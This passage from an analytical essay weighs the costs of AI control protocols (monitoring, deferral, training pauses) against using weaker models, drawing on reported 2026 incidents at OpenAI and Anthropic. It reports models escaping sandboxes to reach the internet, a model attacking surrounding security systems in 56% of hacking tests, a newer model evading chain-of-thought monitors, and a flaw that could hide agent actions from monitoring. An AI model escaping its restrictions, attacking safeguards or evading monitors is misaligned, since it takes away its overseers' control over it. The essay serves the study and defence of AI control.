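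The second pause came after September 20, when a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to reach the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and retested its defences, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The company also decided not to resume training that model, so it may have lost much of the work done on it.

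For the new tests, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*.

Some of the cost continued after the pause ended. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, although it considers such access useful for teaching them to browse, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. The models use stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, describes why isolation is hard. An OpenAI security engineer said that training needs many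 different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere in the world.

Work can partly move to other models during such restrictions. In the week after August 7, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads it analysed. OpenAI reports that other models' use offset about 85% of this decline. But computing power is a poor measure of useful research. If the replacement experiments were only half as valuable per unit of computing power, they would have recovered about 43% of the lost value.

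During a pause, the illustrative developer could similarly send all its tasks to the weaker model, losing its lead over using that model, about $41,000 a day. One 14-day pause and one 11-day pause in the same year would cost about $1.03 million, or 7% of the year's total lead. If all work stopped instead, the loss would be about $3.07 million, or 21%. The weaker model would come out ahead only if all work stopped for more than about four months a year. Only the pause lengths are taken from OpenAI, because OpenAI stopped training and internal work but kept its products available.

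Repairs cost extra. Twenty engineers working on them for two months at $100 an hour would cost $640,000, about half of the capable model's lead for one month. A developer could afford that after a single failure, but one that needed such repairs every month would lose about half the benefit of using the capable model.

On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. A developer should therefore budget some repair time even if it thinks its own safeguards are good.

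### If safeguards weaken as models improve

All these figures describe one model at one time, and its successor might be much harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged that this had happened when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The model card describes the change more strongly, as a "substantial decrease" in monitorability (The Stack, *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*).

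OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but a control protocol cannot rely on it, because Astra could have misbehaved just as often in ways that were harder to see. Tests that check the model's actions without relying on its written reasoning provide stronger evidence.

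In the illustrative deployment, if the monitor catches 5 of the 10 harmful tasks instead of 8 at the same false-positive rate, the safeguards cost the same, but the break-even cost of a missed act falls from $618,000 to about $247,000. Improving the capable model offsets part of this drop. If it completes 90% of tasks instead of 80%, its lead over the weaker model rises to about $1.72 million and the break-even cost rises to $343,000, still far below the original $618,000.

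So a protocol can stay cheap while becoming much less safe. The developer can respond by reviewing more tasks, deferring more of them or using monitors that do not depend on written reasoning, and the capability gap leaves plenty of money for this. But if no combination of these measures brings the risk down to the developer's limit, the weaker model is the better choice, regardless of how much money is left.

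### If one missed act is enough

A monitor that stops 80% of harmful acts is less useful when a single success could be disastrous. Suppose a hostile model makes ten attempts to build a dangerous optimizer, and the protocol has an independent 80% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

That calculation assumes the developer keeps using the model after catching it. If the developer shuts it down for good after the first caught attempt, the model succeeds only if its first attempt gets through, which has a 20% chance. With a 10% chance that the model is hostile, the overall risk is 2%. A firm limit on each task's computing power can also stop an attempt that nobody notices.

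The weaker-model option can also fail through a single mistake, if the developer has underestimated what the model can build. In the earlier example, the developer was 99% sure the model couldn't build an optimizer, so that risk was at most 1%. To match that limit, the control protocol would have to stop 90% of first attempts instead of 80%, leaving aside optimizers that the capable model might build by accident. At the illustrative setting that catches 9 of 10 harmful tasks, the protocol costs about $247,000 a month, or 18% of the capability gap, so the capable model would still be the better choice.

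This reply works only for fairly modest targets. To keep the risk from hostile behaviour at or below 0.1%, the protocol must stop 99% of first attempts, and measuring that rate takes far more evidence than ten invented tasks. Even if a protocol stopped all of 100 independent test attempts, its true success rate could be as low as about 97%, at the 95% confidence level. A capable model's real attempts might also be harder to catch than the test ones. When one mistake is enough and the developer cannot show that the protocol meets the target, the objection succeeds, provided there is better evidence that the weaker model cannot build an optimizer.

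### If weaker models also cause harm

The break-even cost of $618,000 generously assumes that the weaker model causes no harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did.

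This result shows that a less capable model isn't always better behaved. It doesn't show that capability makes models safer, because OpenAI had also changed how it trained Astra to respect restrictions. Sol is also a strong model, much stronger than one a developer would choose for being too weak to write an optimizer.

Ordinary harm from the weaker model strengthens the case for the capable one. If the weaker model caused five minor incidents a month at $20,000 each, the break-even cost of each harmful act missed from the capable model would rise from $618,000 to about $668,000. If the weaker model instead caused one harmful act as costly as one of those, the figure would double to $1.24 million. With two such acts, the weaker model would have no safety advantage.

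A developer may also decide that the weaker model needs the same monitors and reviewers. If these cost the same for both models, the control protocol's only extra cost is the $60,000 for deferral. Still, if the developer has judged the weaker model's abilities correctly, it cannot build the dangerous optimizer. Many small incidents do not add up to the harm that optimizer could cause, so this objection matters mainly when the developer is mostly concerned about ordinary harm.

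### If holding back lets others get ahead

A company that slows down may lose customers, staff or influence to one that does not, and AI companies allow for this risk in their safety policies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened an earlier commitment to pause development in response to its models' capabilities. A year earlier, OpenAI had announced that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025) lists OpenAI's conditions for doing so, which include confirming that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

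Competition is a stronger argument against using the weaker model than against using safeguards, because in the illustrative deployment the control protocol loses 3% of the capable model's value while the weaker model loses 35.5%. The difference may grow if customers leave. If a third of the tasks went to a competitor with a better model, the weaker model's value would fall to about $1.63 million and the break-even point would fall to 43%.

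But some safeguards may place a large burden on a company that adopts them alone. According to InfoCom, Adler doubted that the safety benefits of disconnecting data centres would justify the operational burden for a company that did it alone. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restrictions, so neither company ended up acting alone. When companies follow the same rule, each loses less ground to its competitors, even if its engineering costs are the same.

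Skipping safeguards doesn't reliably save time. OpenAI's two pauses both followed failures of its controls and lasted 25 days in total. Better controls from the start would have taken time too, but might have avoided some of the emergency work. The argument that competition justifies skipping safeguards is most convincing when a safeguard causes long delays and prevents little harm. It doesn't show that the resulting risk is acceptable, because every competitor can use the same argument to justify going faster.

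### Checking a claim that safeguards are cheap

Anyone who hears that a control protocol costs "only a few percent" can ask the following.

- What is the percentage measured against? OpenAI's 20% is a share of the computing power used by the work it monitors. In the illustrative deployment, doubling the monitoring bill to that level takes away only another 0.5% of the capable model's value.
- How well would the weaker model do on the same tasks? The illustrative safeguards are cheap when a completed task is worth $50 but too expensive when it is worth $6.
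- Does the monitoring cover all the work? OpenAI's earlier system left some training and other runs with tools unmonitored, and the company had to extend it after the July incident.
- Does the price include people and lost work? Staff on call, delays, blocked internet access and tasks that users stop submitting may cost more than the monitors.
- How many harmful acts does the protocol stop at that price, and with which model? Results for GPT-5.6 Sol may not hold for Astra.
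- Has anyone outside the company checked? METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
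- What happens after a failure? The price should include an estimate for investigation, repairs and pauses, and the developer should have decided in advance what would make it stop using the model altogether.
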